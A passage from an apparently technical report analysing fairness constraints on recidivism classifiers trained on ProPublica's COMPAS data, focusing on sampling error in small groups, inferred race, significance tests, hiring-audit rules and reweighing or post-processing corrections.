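The test set probably had 2,380 people, which is 33% of the 7,214 defendants, although Delaney and colleagues state that they used 30%, which would be 2,164. Every accuracy they print is a whole number divided by 2,380. The pooled group also had 350 people in the test set, which is 33% of its 1,064 members, while 30% would be about 319. If the test set had 2,380 people, the classifier predicted correctly for 1,574 of them before any intervention.

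Only the accuracy gap was within its limit on the test data, and it had been from the start, at 1.3 points. The ratio of people not flagged to people not re-arrested missed its limit by about a hundredth of a point, and the other measures missed by much more. The recall gap fell from 15.1 to 10.5 points, which was still four times the tolerance. These gaps are averages over the three pairs of groups, so the widest recall gap was about 22.7 points before and 15.8 after. Disparate impact rose from 0.67 to 0.74, still below the 0.975 limit.

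The gap in rejection rates rose from 0.05009 to 0.05022, although the caption says that all the measures improved. The increase is much too small to matter in itself, but it means that setting this limit did not narrow the gap for new people.

With the recall limit, OxonFair removed less than a third of the recall gap and lowered accuracy from 66.1% to 61.2%, or 117 fewer correct predictions. A rule that flagged nobody would be right about 55% of the time, so the limit erased more than two-fifths of the classifier's advantage over that rule. With two large groups, the better methods removed at least two-thirds of the recall gap and usually lowered accuracy by no more than 3 points.

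The limit on specificity reduced accuracy much less. It cut the average gap in false positive rates by a third, from 9.7 to 6.4 points, with two fewer correct predictions. This disparity, which worried ProPublica most, was among those that could be reduced with the least loss of accuracy, though 6.4 points is still well over the tolerance.

The table has no separate rates for the three groups, so readers can't tell who gained. The average gap would shrink if the pooled group's recall rose, but also if it fell and recall for Black defendants fell further. Delaney and colleagues advise users to look first at results by group, because these show directly which people the classifier fails. McConvey, Zhai and colleagues (2026) support this advice in *Fairness Theatre*, which tested six after-the-fact corrections on a system that predicts which students will drop out, using 168,550 records from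 a college in Ontario. The corrections moved disparities from one group to another without consistently reducing them, and small, marginalized groups remained poorly served. Two of the corrections, as implemented, favoured groups that were already better off, because they used a group's size to decide whether it was disadvantaged.

### Guessing race from a criminal record

Delaney and colleagues attribute the instability to the small size of the pooled group. It has about 126 re-arrested people in the test set, so chance alone can move its recall by several percentage points. But the thresholds also depended on guesses about race, and there is good evidence that such guesses can cause a recall constraint to fail even when both groups are large.

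AutoGluon tested the earlier toolkit on the same file with two groups of nearly equal size, 3,696 African-Americans and 3,518 others. It split the data into rough thirds for training, validation and testing, and set the limit of 2.5 points on the validation data. It ran the test twice, once with recorded race and once with guessed race. Gaps are in percentage points.

| Limit | Race used | Gap before | Gap after | Accuracy before | Accuracy after |
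|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recall | Recorded | 23.6 | 0.5 | 66.6% | 67.6% |
| Recall | Guessed | 23.2 | 12.1 | 67.3% | 58.4% |
| Share flagged | Recorded | 28.3 | 3.3 | 66.6% | 65.9% |
| Share flagged | Guessed | 21.8 | 3.4 | 67.3% | 58.4% |

With recorded race, the recall gap almost disappeared and accuracy rose slightly. With guessed race, about half of the gap remained, and accuracy dropped to within 4 points of what flagging nobody would achieve. The comparison is imperfect because the run with recorded race also let the classifier use race to predict re-arrest. The remaining recall gap of 0.5 points in that run is also partly luck. The gap in false negative rates always equals the gap in recall, but when AutoGluon limited the false negative gap instead, 4.2 points remained with recorded race and 10.8 with guessed race. The difference between using recorded and guessed race is large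 in both cases.

Guessing people's race makes threshold changes less effective at closing a recall gap. Suppose the second classifier labels 70% of Black defendants and 30% of the others as Black. To raise recall for the others, OxonFair lowers the threshold for people labelled "other". If this adds 10 points of recall among everyone with that label, it reaches 70% of the others and 30% of Black defendants, so recall rises by 7 points for the others and 3 points for Black defendants. The gap closes by 4 points, compared with 10 if the labels were correct. Closing the same gap therefore requires moving the thresholds much further apart, and each step away from the most accurate threshold causes more errors.

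Predicting race with 70% accuracy would be quite good on these data. *Weak Proxies are Sufficient and Preferable for Fairness with Missing Sensitive Attributes* (2022) used defendants' names to predict whether they were Black, and its three classifiers averaged 68.85% accuracy. Labelling everyone Black would be correct for 51% of ProPublica's file. AutoGluon's second classifier did not use names. It predicted race from sex, age, the degree of the charge and counts of earlier offences, so in effect it sorted defendants by age and criminal record.

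The pooled group probably fares worst under such guesses. It makes up only 15% of the file and combines several ethnic groups, whose members' records need not be similar. A classifier trained to maximize accuracy will probably guess the smallest group only when the evidence is strong. If it seldom does, most members of the pooled group get one of the other two thresholds, and the threshold meant for them hardly affects them. This is an inference from the group sizes, since the published results do not include the guesses.

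In research on other data, Kenfack, Kahou and Aïvodji (2023), in *Fairness Under Demographic Scarce Regime*, imposed fairness constraints during training on five datasets. Using inferred groups reduced unfairness but lowered accuracy more than using the true groups did. They attributed much of this loss to people whose group was hard to infer. When they applied the constraint only to people whose group their classifier could infer with confidence, the results improved and, in most of their tests, were better than those from constraints based on the true groups. OxonFair's extra threshold for uncertain cases addresses the same problem, but neither method helps much if nearly everyone in a small group is an uncertain case.

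Delaney and colleagues' hate speech experiments also support their emphasis on scarce data. They set thresholds by inferred group, then by true group, and found no reliable improvement. In the Polish part of a Twitter dataset, using true gender reduced the recall gap between men and women from 8.5 to 6.0 points when OxonFair maximized accuracy. When it maximized balanced accuracy, which gives hateful and harmless posts equal weight, using true gender increased the gap from 7.3 to 13.0 points. One gender had only 13 hateful posts in the validation data and 29 in the test data, so such swings are not surprising. They concluded that the shortage of data limited them more than having to infer the groups did. The same test on the three COMPAS groups would have been useful, but the table gives results only for inferred race.

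### Overfitting and a single split

The experiment used the same training data to fit the re-arrest classifier, fit the race classifier and choose the thresholds. XGBoost did not memorise the outcomes. If it had, it would have met the recall limit without any change, and accuracy on the test data would not have fallen by 5 points. Milder overfitting is still possible, and it could also affect the race classifier. If that classifier were more accurate on the training data than on new defendants, thresholds that worked well in training would work less well on the new defendants.

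The results for demographic parity make explanations based on guessed race alone less convincing. With guessed race, AutoGluon reduced the gap in the share flagged to 3.4 points, while Delaney and colleagues were left with an average gap of 9.7. Chance also affects demographic parity less than it affects recall, because demographic parity uses all 350 people in the pooled group and not only those who were re-arrested. Something else must have contributed, most likely the third group or the reuse of the training data. AutoGluon's experiment had neither, so it can't be used to choose between them.

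The result for the rejection rate is similarly ambiguous. The number of correct predictions did not change and the gap barely moved, so OxonFair probably left the thresholds almost unchanged. Perhaps the gap was already below 2.5 points on the training data, either because the classifier had overfitted or because the training sample happened to look fair. Or perhaps no combination of thresholds could meet the limit, and the program returned the closest one it found. The gaps on the training data would show which explanation is right, but the table gives only the gaps on the test data.

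All eleven results also come from one random split of the data, without error bars. The figures are given to six decimal places, although one person can change the pooled group's recall by 0.8 points. A different split could have given a recall gap of 7 or 14 points after the intervention. It would also have changed the gap before the intervention, so the 4.6-point improvement is uncertain too.

The recall result therefore has at least four possible causes: the small group, the use of guessed race, overfitting, and chance in how the data was split. AutoGluon's experiment makes it likely that guessing race accounts for a good part of the remaining gap and of the lost accuracy. The small group's contribution is unknown. Measuring it would require running the three-group experiment with recorded race, reporting the gaps on the training data, and repeating the experiment over many splits.

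Delaney and colleagues argue that a lack of data about a group is a major cause of unfair classifiers and also "makes it hard for any toolkit to detect or rectify unfairness". Their documentation gives the example of the Adult data, where African Americans are about 10% of the records and about 10% of them have high incomes. If a classifier gets 10% of those high-income cases wrong, the errors that matter for equal opportunity are 0.1% of the data. The problem is less severe in the COMPAS data because re-arrest is common, so the pooled group's re-arrested members make up about 5% of the test set. For constraints that hold reliably in every group, Delaney and colleagues recommend rebalanced datasets or much larger ones than overall accuracy requires.

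## How far a rate measured on 350 people can be off

A test set is a sample, so the same classifier would have a somewhat different recall on another sample from the same population. The difference between a measured rate and the population's true rate is the sampling error. Its likely size depends mainly on how many people the rate is calculated from, and for the pooled group it is several times larger than a tolerance of 2.5 points.

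### The error of a single rate

Suppose a classifier flags each re-arrested person with probability p, its true recall. Score each flagged person 1 and each missed person 0. The scores average p, and their variance (the average squared distance from p) is p(1 − p)² + (1 − p)p², which simplifies to p(1 − p). For n independent people the variances add up to np(1 − p). Recall is the total score divided by n, which divides the variance by n². The square root of the result is the standard error, the typical size of the sampling error:

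√(p(1 − p) / n)

In about 95% of samples, the measured rate lies within 1.96 standard errors of the true one.

The n in this formula counts only the people the rate describes. For the pooled group's recall in Delaney and colleagues' test set, n is about 126, not 350. If recall is 42%, as it was under COMPAS, the standard error is √(0.42 × 0.58 / 126), or 4.4 points. The 95% interval is 42% ± 8.6 points, or about 33% to 51%.

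The table repeats the calculation for other rates. All its figures are calculated from COMPAS rates based on ProPublica's counts, for a test set of 2,380 people.

| Group and rate | People the rate is about | Rate | 95% interval, in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pooled group, share flagged | 350 | 27% | ±4.7 |
| Pooled group, false positive rate | 224 | 19% | ±5.1 |
| Pooled group, recall | 126 | 42% | ±8.6 |
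| White, recall | 319 | 52% | ±5.5 |
| Black, recall | 627 | 72% | ±3.5 |

The simple formula becomes unreliable when n is very small. For that reason, *meval* (Sutariya and Petersen, 2025), a toolbox for checking medical imaging models group by group, uses the Wilson interval, which is more reliable for small groups. For 126 people, the Wilson interval runs from 34% to 51%, so the simple formula is accurate enough here.

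The error shrinks with the square root of n, so halving it takes four times as many people. An interval of ±2.5 points for the pooled group's recall would need 1.96² × 0.42 × 0.58 / 0.025², or about 1,500 re-arrested people. At the group's base rate of 36%, that means about 4,100 members in the test data alone, while ProPublica's whole file has 1,064.

### The error of a gap

A gap combines the sampling errors of two rates. Because the two groups consist of different people, the errors are independent and their variances add. The standard error of the gap is

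√(p₁(1 − p₁) / n₁ + p₂(1 − p₂) / n₂)

This is always larger than the standard error of either rate.

A classifier with a true recall of 60% in all three groups would satisfy equal opportunity perfectly. The next table, also calculated, shows what a researcher would measure for it in test sets like Delaney and colleagues'.

| Pair of groups | Standard error of the gap | Average measured gap | Test samples with a gap above 2.5 points |
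|---|---|---|---|
| Black and white | 3.4 points | 2.7 points | 46% |
| Black and pooled | 4.8 points | 3.8 points | 60% |
| White and pooled | 5.2 points | 4.1 points | 63% |

Delaney and colleagues averaged the three gaps. By that average, the same perfectly fair classifier would fail in about two-thirds of test samples. It would fail in close to half even when comparing only the two large groups.

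An unfair classifier can also pass. If true recall were 60% for Black defendants and 55% for the pooled group, the measured gap would be within 2.5 points in about 24% of test samples, compared with 40% if there were no true gap. A single pass is therefore weak evidence that a classifier is fair.

Larger gaps are easier to tell from chance. The widest recall gap left in Delaney and colleagues' experiment was 15.8 points, and sampling error alone would produce a gap that wide in fewer than one test sample in 100. Their classifier's recall almost certainly differed between the groups, although the true gap could have been several points smaller or larger.

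Adding people to the pooled group would reduce the error in the measured gap between the two groups, but only up to a point. At a recall of 60%, the 627 re-arrested Black defendants alone contribute an error of ±3.8 points, so no number of added people would bring the error in the gap down to ±2.5 points.

### Why measured gaps run too large

In the table above, the average measured gap is well above zero although the true gap is zero. Sampling error makes one group's recall look too high in some samples and too low in others. These errors would average out over many samples if the gap kept its sign, but a constraint uses the absolute value, so errors in both directions count as unfairness. Lum, Zhang and Bower (2022), in *De-biasing "bias" measurement*, proved that this upward bias affects several common summaries of the differences between groups. In simulations, they found it in all six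 summaries they examined, including the largest difference and the largest ratio.

The bias grows with the number of groups, because the largest gap is between the highest and lowest measured rates, and chance tends to push these further apart when there are more groups. If every group had 126 re-arrested people and a true recall of 60%, the largest measured gap would average 4.9 points with two groups, 7.4 with three and 13.4 with ten. These figures are for groups of equal size, but for the same reason, a finer breakdown by race can make the same classifier look less fair.

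Lum and colleagues propose measuring the variance of the rates between groups, because its bias has a simple formula. On average, the measured variance exceeds the true variance by the mean of the groups' squared standard errors, which a researcher can estimate and subtract. For COMPAS recall in ProPublica's full file, this correction only lowers the standard deviation between the three groups from 15.3 to 15.2 points, because the differences between groups are much larger than the standard errors.

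Researchers usually put an interval around such a summary with the bootstrap, which draws new samples from the test data with replacement, recomputes the summary for each, and takes the range that holds the middle 95% of the results. But each redrawn sample adds a second round of sampling error to the one already in the test data. Lum and colleagues simulated 5,000 people in 100 groups. When all groups had the same true accuracy, the 95% intervals for the uncorrected variance never contained the true value in 1,000 trials. Subtracting one round of error did not help in this case, but after subtracting both, the intervals contained the true value in over 99% of trials. On the Adult data, the uncorrected intervals indicated real differences in recall between racial groups, while the doubly corrected interval included zero.

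Ratios between groups' rates are also unreliable when a group is small. *Analyzing the Relationship Between Difference and Ratio-Based Fairness Metrics* (Yeh, Metevier and colleagues, 2024) recommends limiting the ratio between two groups' rates unless the application gives a reason to prefer the difference. Its example is a classifier with false positive rates of 2% and 1%, where the difference is only one point but one group's risk is double the other's. The argument is good when the groups are large, but among the pooled group's 224 people without a re-arrest, 2% is about four people and 1% about two, so chance could easily produce or erase the doubling.

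Ratio limits can also be stricter than they look. When the share flagged is 45%, Delaney and colleagues' limit of 0.975 allows a difference of only about one percentage point. If a classifier truly flagged 45% of both Black defendants and the pooled group, the measured ratio would still miss that limit in about 71% of test samples.

In the smallest groups, some rates are undefined. *Algorithmic Accountability in Small Data* (Briscoe, Kepler and colleagues, 2025) counts the cases in which 21 common measures require division by zero. Recall, for example, has no value when nobody in the group was re-arrested. ProPublica's file lists 18 Native American defendants, so a third of the data would contain about six. At the pooled group's base rate, there is a 7% chance that none of the six was re-arrested. If two were re-arrested, recall could only be 0%, 50% or 100%.

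Briscoe and colleagues suggest comparing a small group's result with the results that groups of its size would produce if they had the reference group's true rates. For example, if the reference group's accuracy is 75%, a group of 100 with 80% accuracy scores higher than about 90% of such groups would, which is not unusual enough to rule out chance by the normal standard. They also propose smoothing a small group's counts with information from other groups. This makes the estimates more stable, but it can hide part of a real difference from an auditor.

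### A test that adapts to the size of the group

Ferrara, Cozzi and colleagues (2025), in *Size-adaptive Hypothesis Testing for Fairness*, replace the fixed tolerance with a statistical test. They report a violation when sampling error alone could not plausibly explain the measured gap. They developed the method mainly for demographic parity, which compares the share of favourable predictions in a group with the share among everyone else.

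The procedure first counts the favourable and unfavourable predictions inside the group and outside it. If all four counts are at least 30, it uses a Wald test, which divides the gap by its standard error and reports a violation if the result is beyond ±1.96. Ferrara and colleagues support this test by proving that the measured gap approaches a normal distribution as the sample grows, and they extend the proof to recall and other rates built from the same kinds of counts.

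The pooled group is large enough for the Wald test. COMPAS would flag about 53 of the group's 126 re-arrested members and miss about 73. Their recall is 23 points below that of all other defendants, with an interval of ±9 points in a test set of 2,380, so the gap would count as a violation under the test. These figures are calculated from ProPublica's counts.

If any count is below 30, the procedure switches to a Bayesian method, which starts with a prior distribution over the possible rates and updates it with the data. Ferrara and colleagues use a Dirichlet prior, a standard distribution for shares that add up to one. In its flat form, this prior in effect adds one imaginary person to each of the four counts. The procedure then draws many sets of shares from the updated distribution and computes the gap for each. The middle 95% of these gaps form a credible interval, and the procedure reports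 a violation if the interval excludes zero.

Small groups need a different method because the Wald formula can give them intervals that are far too narrow. If a classifier gives everyone in a group the same prediction, the estimated p(1 − p) is zero, so the formula gives the group's rate a margin of error of zero. One group in the Adult data had only two test members, and the Wald interval for its gap ran from −20.4 to −19.2 points. The bootstrap interval was the same, since resampling two identical predictions always gives the same result. The Bayesian interval ran from −19.0 to 48.8 points.

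The Bayesian interval depends heavily on the prior in a group this small. The interval extends so far upwards because the flat prior pulls the group's rate towards 50%. With one of the priors that Ferrara and colleagues based on the training data, the interval ran from −24.0 to 1.4 points. For a group of 1,522, the choice of prior moved the ends of the interval by only a point or two. The choice of 30 as the switching point matters little, since the number of violations found on the Adult data was nearly the same for every switching point from 10 to 1,000.

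Ferrara and colleagues applied their test to the COMPAS data with XGBoost, over 20 random splits, for groups defined by race, age, sex and their combinations. They compared it with a fixed limit of 10 points. One small group had a violation under the fixed limit in about half of the splits, depending on who was in the test data, but had none under their test in any split. For a larger group, the fixed limit again gave inconsistent results, while their test found a violation every time. They also applied the test to equal opportunity, where the intervals were wider because the measure includes fewer people. They treated no re-arrest as the positive outcome, so those results cover people who were not re-arrested, the group ProPublica worried about, and correspond to gaps in the false positive rate.

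The method also shows when a group is too small to audit this way. If a classifier gives unfavourable results to half of all people, at least nine members of a group of ten must receive one before the test detects a disadvantage. If it gives them to 90% of people, the test cannot detect a disadvantage in any group smaller than 35, even if every member gets the unfavourable result. *Statistical and Structural Approaches to Algorithmic Fairness*, a later doctoral thesis (Ferrara, 2026), describes the smallest detectable disparity for a group of a given size as the resolution limit of fairness.

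The procedure applies the same 5% standard to each group, so an auditor who tests 20 groups that a classifier treats equally should still expect about one false alarm. Sutariya and Petersen reduce this risk with the Holm–Bonferroni correction, which requires stronger evidence as the number of tests rises. Without a tolerance, a test on a very large group can also flag a gap too small to matter. A tolerance may be arbitrary, but it specifies how much inequality someone considers acceptable, which a significance test cannot do.

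### Recall measured on 18 students

The college dropout study by McConvey and colleagues gives a more extreme example than COMPAS. Only 42 of the 42,138 student records in its test data belonged to students of unknown gender, a category that combined non-binary students with those whose gender was missing. Recall, the share of successful students whom the classifier predicted to succeed, was 0.67 for this group, with a 95% bootstrap interval from 0.44 to 0.88.

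The published rates imply that 18 of the 42 students succeeded and that the classifier correctly identified 12 of them, so one student changes recall by 5.6 points. Three of the six corrections raised the group's recall from 0.67 to 0.72, a gain of one student. The interval is still narrow enough to show large differences. After calibration, which makes predicted probabilities more reliable, recall was 0.97 for women and 0.93 for men, both above the upper end of the interval for students of unknown gender.

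Another correction raised the group's recall to 1.00, and the bootstrap gave an interval from 1.00 to 1.00. As in the two-person group above, this interval is too narrow, because the next successful student might well be misclassified. A Wilson interval calculated from the same 18 students would run from 0.82 to 1.00.

The bootstrap also kept the classifier and each correction's learned settings fixed. Its intervals show how the results might vary with different test students, but not how the classifier or its thresholds would change with different training records. The standard errors calculated above for the COMPAS data have the same limitation. In Delaney and colleagues' experiment, only about 714 members of the pooled group were available for training, so the thresholds depended partly on chance, and an interval calculated for one fixed classifier understates the full uncertainty about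 a fairness method.

### Small groups in official rules

Hiring regulators faced this problem long before researchers began experimenting on the COMPAS data. The *Uniform Guidelines on Employee Selection Procedures* (1978) were still in the Code of Federal Regulations in June 2026. Under their four-fifths rule, US enforcement agencies generally treat a group's selection rate as evidence of adverse impact if it is below 80% of the highest group's rate. The Code of Federal Regulations (2024) makes an exception for differences beyond this threshold that rest on small numbers and are not statistically significant, and it allows agencies to act on smaller differences that are significant "in both statistical and practical terms".

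The exception is needed for cases such as an employer hiring 40 of 100 applicants from one group and 3 of 10 from another. The ratio of the hiring rates is 0.75, which fails the rule, but one more hire from the smaller group would make it 1.0.

New York City requires employers who use automated hiring tools to have them audited for bias. The audit must report a selection rate and an impact ratio for each category (AGORA, *NYC Rules Amendment for Automated Employment Decisionmaking Tools*). The city's consumer and worker protection department lets auditors leave a category out of the impact ratios if it makes up less than 2% of the data (NYC DCWP, *Notice of Adoption of Final Rule for Local Law 144*, 2023). The published summary must still justify the exclusion and give the category's number of applicants and its rate, according to the National Law Review. An employer with too little historical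 data for a statistically significant audit may use test data instead, but must explain how it obtained them (Mufson, Moss and Lamm, *10 Ways NYC AI Discrimination Rules May Affect Employers*, 2023).

The federal exception depends on sampling error, but the city's 2% cutoff depends on a group's share of the data, which is a poor guide to sampling error. An auditor could exclude a group of 19,000 from a file of a million applicants, even though that group's rates would be very precise, but would have to keep a group of 10 in a file of 500. Neither set of rules applies to criminal justice, but if applied to ProPublica's file, the 2% cutoff would exclude the 32 Asian and 18 Native American defendants and keep the pooled group, which makes up 15% of the file.

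### What an insignificant gap leaves open

Significance tests reduce false alarms, but they can also let an unfair classifier pass. Under COMPAS, recall was 10 points lower for the pooled group than for white defendants. In ProPublica's full file, this gap has an interval of about ±6 points, so chance is an unlikely explanation. Yet an auditor with a test set of 2,380 people would find a gap of this size significant only about half the time. A developer could improve the chance of passing by collecting less data about a group.

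Lum and colleagues caution that a small measured disparity does not guarantee that a system is fair. A statistically insignificant disparity does not guarantee it either. Equivalence testing is stricter and puts the burden of proof on the developer. The classifier passes only if the whole interval for the gap lies within the tolerance, fails only if the whole interval lies outside it, and is otherwise undecided.

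With 350 people from the pooled group, no classifier with recall near 60% could pass a 2.5-point limit in this way. The interval for the gap with Black defendants is ±9.4 points, so even a measured gap of zero would be compatible with a true gap of 9 points. An interval of ±2.5 points would require about 2,950 re-arrested people in each of the two groups, which for the pooled group means about 8,200 people in the test set.

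When the data can't show whether a classifier is fair, statistics alone can't determine what should happen. Requiring defendants to prove that a classifier is unfair gives the smallest groups the least protection, because they have the least data. If developers must instead prove that it is fair to within 2.5 points, none of the classifiers that researchers have trained on ProPublica's file could be approved, because the file is too small.

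## The same methods on different samples of the data

The standard errors above come from a formula, but researchers have also measured the instability directly by repeating fairness experiments on different samples of the same records. One experiment on the COMPAS data kept each classifier fixed and changed only the people in the test data. Another changed the training and test data together, so its results also include the effect of training on different people's records.

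### Twelve classifiers and 800 test sets

In *Robustness of Fairness*, Kamp, Li Zhao and Kutty (2021) trained logistic regression classifiers on 5,000 of the 6,150 Black and white defendants in ProPublica's file and held out the other 1,150. They built four basic versions, with or without race as an input and with or without regularization, a penalty that keeps a model simple. They then post-processed each version twice, once for equal opportunity and once for equalized odds, which made twelve classifiers including the four originals.

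To imitate new test data, they used the bootstrap to draw 800 test sets of 1,150 people each from the held-out group, and measured every classifier on each set. The table gives the results without regularization, in percentage points. The recall gap is 100 minus their "degree of fairness". The spread is the standard deviation over the 800 draws, calculated from the published variance.

| Race as an input | Constraint | Accuracy | Spread of accuracy | Average recall gap | Spread of recall gap |
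|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No | None | 62.2% | 1.5 | 21.7 | 4.5 |
| No | Equal opportunity | 58.7% | 1.5 | 3.5 | 2.5 |
| No | Equalized odds | 58.6% | 1.4 | 3.7 | 2.8 |
| Yes | None | 62.7% | 1.4 | 38.5 | 4.5 |
| Yes | Equal opportunity | 56.6% | 1.4 | 3.8 | 2.8 |
| Yes | Equalized odds | 57.0% | 1.5 | 4.3 | 3.2 |

Without a constraint, the recall gap had about ten times the variance of accuracy, or three times the spread. Kamp and colleagues correctly conclude that fairness measures are less robust than performance measures, but this is mostly because fairness measures are calculated from fewer people. Accuracy uses all 1,150 people in a test set, while the recall gap compares the rate for about 355 re-arrested Black defendants with the rate for about 180 re-arrested white defendants. If recall were 60% in one group and 40% in the other, the formula for sampling error would give a spread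 of 4.5 points, the same as in the experiment.

With the constraints, the spread of the gap falls from 4.5 points to about 3, mostly because the gap is now measured without its sign. A gap of 4 points in favour of one group and a gap of 4 points in favour of the other are 8 points apart, but both count as 4. If the signed gap varied around zero with its original spread of 4.5 points, the gap without its sign would average 3.6 points and have a spread of 2.7. The constrained classifiers' results are close to these figures, so the constraints moved the average signed gap close to zero but left the sampling error almost unchanged. A classifier like this would have a gap within 2.5 points of zero in only about 42% of such test sets.

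Narrowing the gap also made the classifier less accurate. Predicting that nobody would be re-arrested would have been right for about 53% of these defendants. With race as an input, the classifier was about 9 percentage points more accurate than that rule without the constraint on recall, and about 3 points more accurate with it. Kamp and colleagues suspect that some of these classifiers are close to a degenerate kind of fairness, in which predictions are equally uninformative for everyone.

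They also report that the instability mostly harms disadvantaged groups, here Black defendants. Their evidence is which group had higher recall in each draw, and they count higher recall for Black defendants as unfair to them. Without constraints, the gap was 22 points with a spread of 4.5, so it would almost never change direction. Its direction therefore reflects a lasting difference between the groups and has little to do with instability. With the constraints, the remaining gaps were still mostly unfair to Black defendants, which suggests that the correction was slightly too small for these held-out people. But all 800 draws came from the same 1,150 people, so a different held-out group might have shown the opposite.

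The experiment left out the pooled group. A held-out set of 1,150 defendants from the whole file would include about 61 re-arrested members of that group. If recall for each group were the same as COMPAS's, the recall gap between Black defendants and the pooled group would have a spread of about 6.8 points.

### Reweighing and flipping predictions

In *Debiasing classifiers*, Agrawal, Bischl and colleagues (2020) tested three corrections, two of them widely used. They retrained their classifiers for every new sample.

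*Reweighing* is a pre-processing method for demographic parity. It makes some training records count more than others, so that group and outcome are unrelated in the weighted data. A record from group s with outcome y gets the weight

Pr(Y = y) × Pr(S = s) / Pr(Y = y, S = s)

The numerator is the share of such records expected if group and outcome were independent, and the denominator is their actual share. Suppose 40 of 100 people were re-arrested. Group A has 60 people, of whom 30 were re-arrested, and group B has 40 people, of whom 10 were re-arrested.

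| Group and outcome | People | Weight | Weighted count |
|---|---|---|---|
| A, re-arrested | 30 | 0.8 | 24 |
| A, not re-arrested | 30 | 1.2 | 36 |
| B, re-arrested | 10 | 1.6 | 16 |
| B, not re-arrested | 30 | 0.8 | 24 |

The weighted re-arrest rate is now 40% in both groups. The same calculation on ProPublica's file would give a re-arrested member of the pooled group a weight of 1.25 and a re-arrested Black defendant a weight of 0.88. Agrawal and colleagues show that similar weights can target recall or the false positive rate, but no single set of weights works for equalized odds, because its two requirements need different weights.

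*Equalized-odds post-processing* changes some of the classifier's predictions at random. For each group, it calculates the probability of removing a flag and the probability of adding one, so that each error rate is equal across groups with as few changes as possible. Suppose groups A and B each have 60 people who were re-arrested and 60 who were not.

| People flagged | A, before | A, after | B, before | B, after |
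|---|---|---|---|---|
| Of the 60 re-arrested | 48 | 40 | 36 | 40 |
| Of the 60 not re-arrested | 24 | 20 | 12 | 20 |

Before the correction, recall is 80% in A and 60% in B, and the false positive rates are 40% and 20%. The method removes one in six flags in A, and in B it flags one in six of the people who had no flag. Recall becomes 67% and the false positive rate 33% in both groups. The number of correct predictions falls from 84 to 80 in each group, because the method picks people at random and doesn't know which flags are wrong. (The table gives the average result of the random choices.)

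The probabilities are only as accurate as the rates used to calculate them. If group B's true recall were 54% and it had measured 60% by chance, flagging one in six of its unflagged members would raise its recall on new people to 62%, not 67%. The 6-point error in measured recall would leave a 5-point gap after the correction.

The third method, which Agrawal and colleagues call NLinProg, also flips predictions but can target any mixture of fairness and accuracy measures. They built it to study how post-processing behaves and advise against using it in general.

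### One hundred splits

Agrawal and colleagues applied the three methods to random forests, which combine many decision trees, in nine experiments on different datasets. In each experiment, they ran ten rounds of ten-fold cross-validation, for a total of 100 splits into training and test data. In each round, they shuffled the records, divided them into ten parts, and tested on each part once after training on the other nine.

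The COMPAS experiment measured fairness by comparing false positive rates across races. It divided the lower rate by the higher one, so a ratio of 1 means equal rates. The COMPAS score itself would get 0.52 for Black and white defendants (23.45% divided by 44.85%). Agrawal and colleagues compared this ratio before and after the correction for every split.

Equalized-odds post-processing made essentially no difference to fairness or accuracy on the COMPAS data. This is surprising because equal false positive rates are one of the two things the method is designed to produce. One possible reason is overfitting. If the method calculated its probabilities from the forests' predictions on their own training data, there may have been little to correct.

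Across the nine datasets, the results varied widely from split to split, and a method that worked on one split could have no effect on another. In nearly all experiments, the correction worsened the fairness ratio on many splits. Accuracy usually fell, sometimes severely. In four experiments, all on datasets other than COMPAS, none of the three methods reached equal rates.

Sampling error in the test data explains some of this variation. A tenth of ProPublica's file has about 180 Black and 149 white defendants without a re-arrest. On samples of that size, the ratio for the COMPAS score would range from roughly 0.4 to 0.7, although the score never changes. Agrawal and colleagues measured each classifier before and after the correction on the same people, which cancels only part of this error. Their test sets were small by design, and a researcher who tests on a third of the file would see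 less variation.

Another part of the explanation is that some methods targeted one kind of fairness while the experiments measured another. Six of the nine experiments compared groups by how often flagged or unflagged people had the predicted outcome. By Chouldechova's identity, equalizing error rates can push groups further apart on these measures when base rates differ, even with unlimited data. Agrawal and colleagues accept this explanation for a follow-up experiment on the Adult data, in which equalized-odds post-processing steadily widened the PPV gap. The explanation doesn't apply to equalized-odds post-processing in their COMPAS experiment, where the method targeted the rate they measured.

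### Dividing by the group's share

Agrawal and colleagues also offer a theorem to explain the variation. They combine accuracy and fairness in one quantity,

L = λ × (error rate) + (1 − λ) × φ

where φ is a penalty that grows with the gap between groups, and λ sets the balance between the two. At λ = 1 only accuracy matters, and at λ = 0 only fairness. If a researcher measures L on m people, the difference between the measured and the true value, multiplied by √m, approaches a normal distribution as m grows. The variance of that distribution has four terms. Two of them describe how errors vary within groups and how error rates differ between groups. A third covers the link between errors and the rate in the fairness penalty. The remaining term comes from the penalty alone:

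(1 − λ)² × Σ k² σ² / π

The sum is over the groups. For each group, σ² is the variance of the constrained rate, k is the sensitivity of the penalty to that rate, and π is the group's share of the population. Each term is divided by π, so a small group contributes far more variance than a large one.

The pooled group makes up 14.7% of ProPublica's file, and Black defendants make up 51.2%. Dividing σ² by these shares multiplies it by 6.8 for the pooled group and by 2.0 for Black defendants. If σ² and k are the same for both groups, the pooled group therefore contributes about 3.5 times as much variance, and its contribution to the standard deviation is 1.9 times as large.

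Agrawal and colleagues write that the standard deviation grows as 1/π, which would make the pooled group's contribution 3.5 times as large instead of 1.9. But their theorem makes the variance proportional to 1/π, which implies a standard deviation proportional to 1/√π. They tested the prediction on 20,000 artificial records and found curves with the general shape of an inverse relationship, but 1/√π also falls steeply at first and then flattens. Comparing two group shares would distinguish the formulas, because shrinking a group from 40% of the data to 10% should quadruple the standard deviation under 1/π and double it under 1/√π.

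Dividing the variance by m gives the error for an actual sample, and the term then contains σ² / (mπ). Since mπ is the number of people in the group, this is the formula for sampling error again. For recall, only re-arrested people count. Those in the pooled group make up 5.3% of the file, and those who are Black make up 26.4%, so the standard error of recall is about 2.2 times as large for the pooled group if σ² is the same.

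The theorem concerns one given classifier measured on different samples, as in the Michigan experiment. It does not cover training, so it is weaker evidence than Agrawal and colleagues suggest that imposing a fairness constraint makes the trained classifier more variable. The theorem also requires a smooth penalty. The usual penalty, the absolute gap, has a kink at zero, so the theorem does not apply to an exactly fair classifier, which the constraint is meant to produce.

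### Correcting only part of the gap

When a correction is based on uncertain rates, a weaker one may work better on new people. Agrawal and colleagues call this *partial debiasing*. For reweighing, they move each weight part of the way from 1 to its full value, so at half strength a weight of 1.6 becomes 1.3. For post-processing, they scale down the probabilities of changing a prediction. In the example above, half strength removes one in twelve flags in group A and flags one in twelve unflagged people in group B, which reduces both gaps from 20 points to 10.

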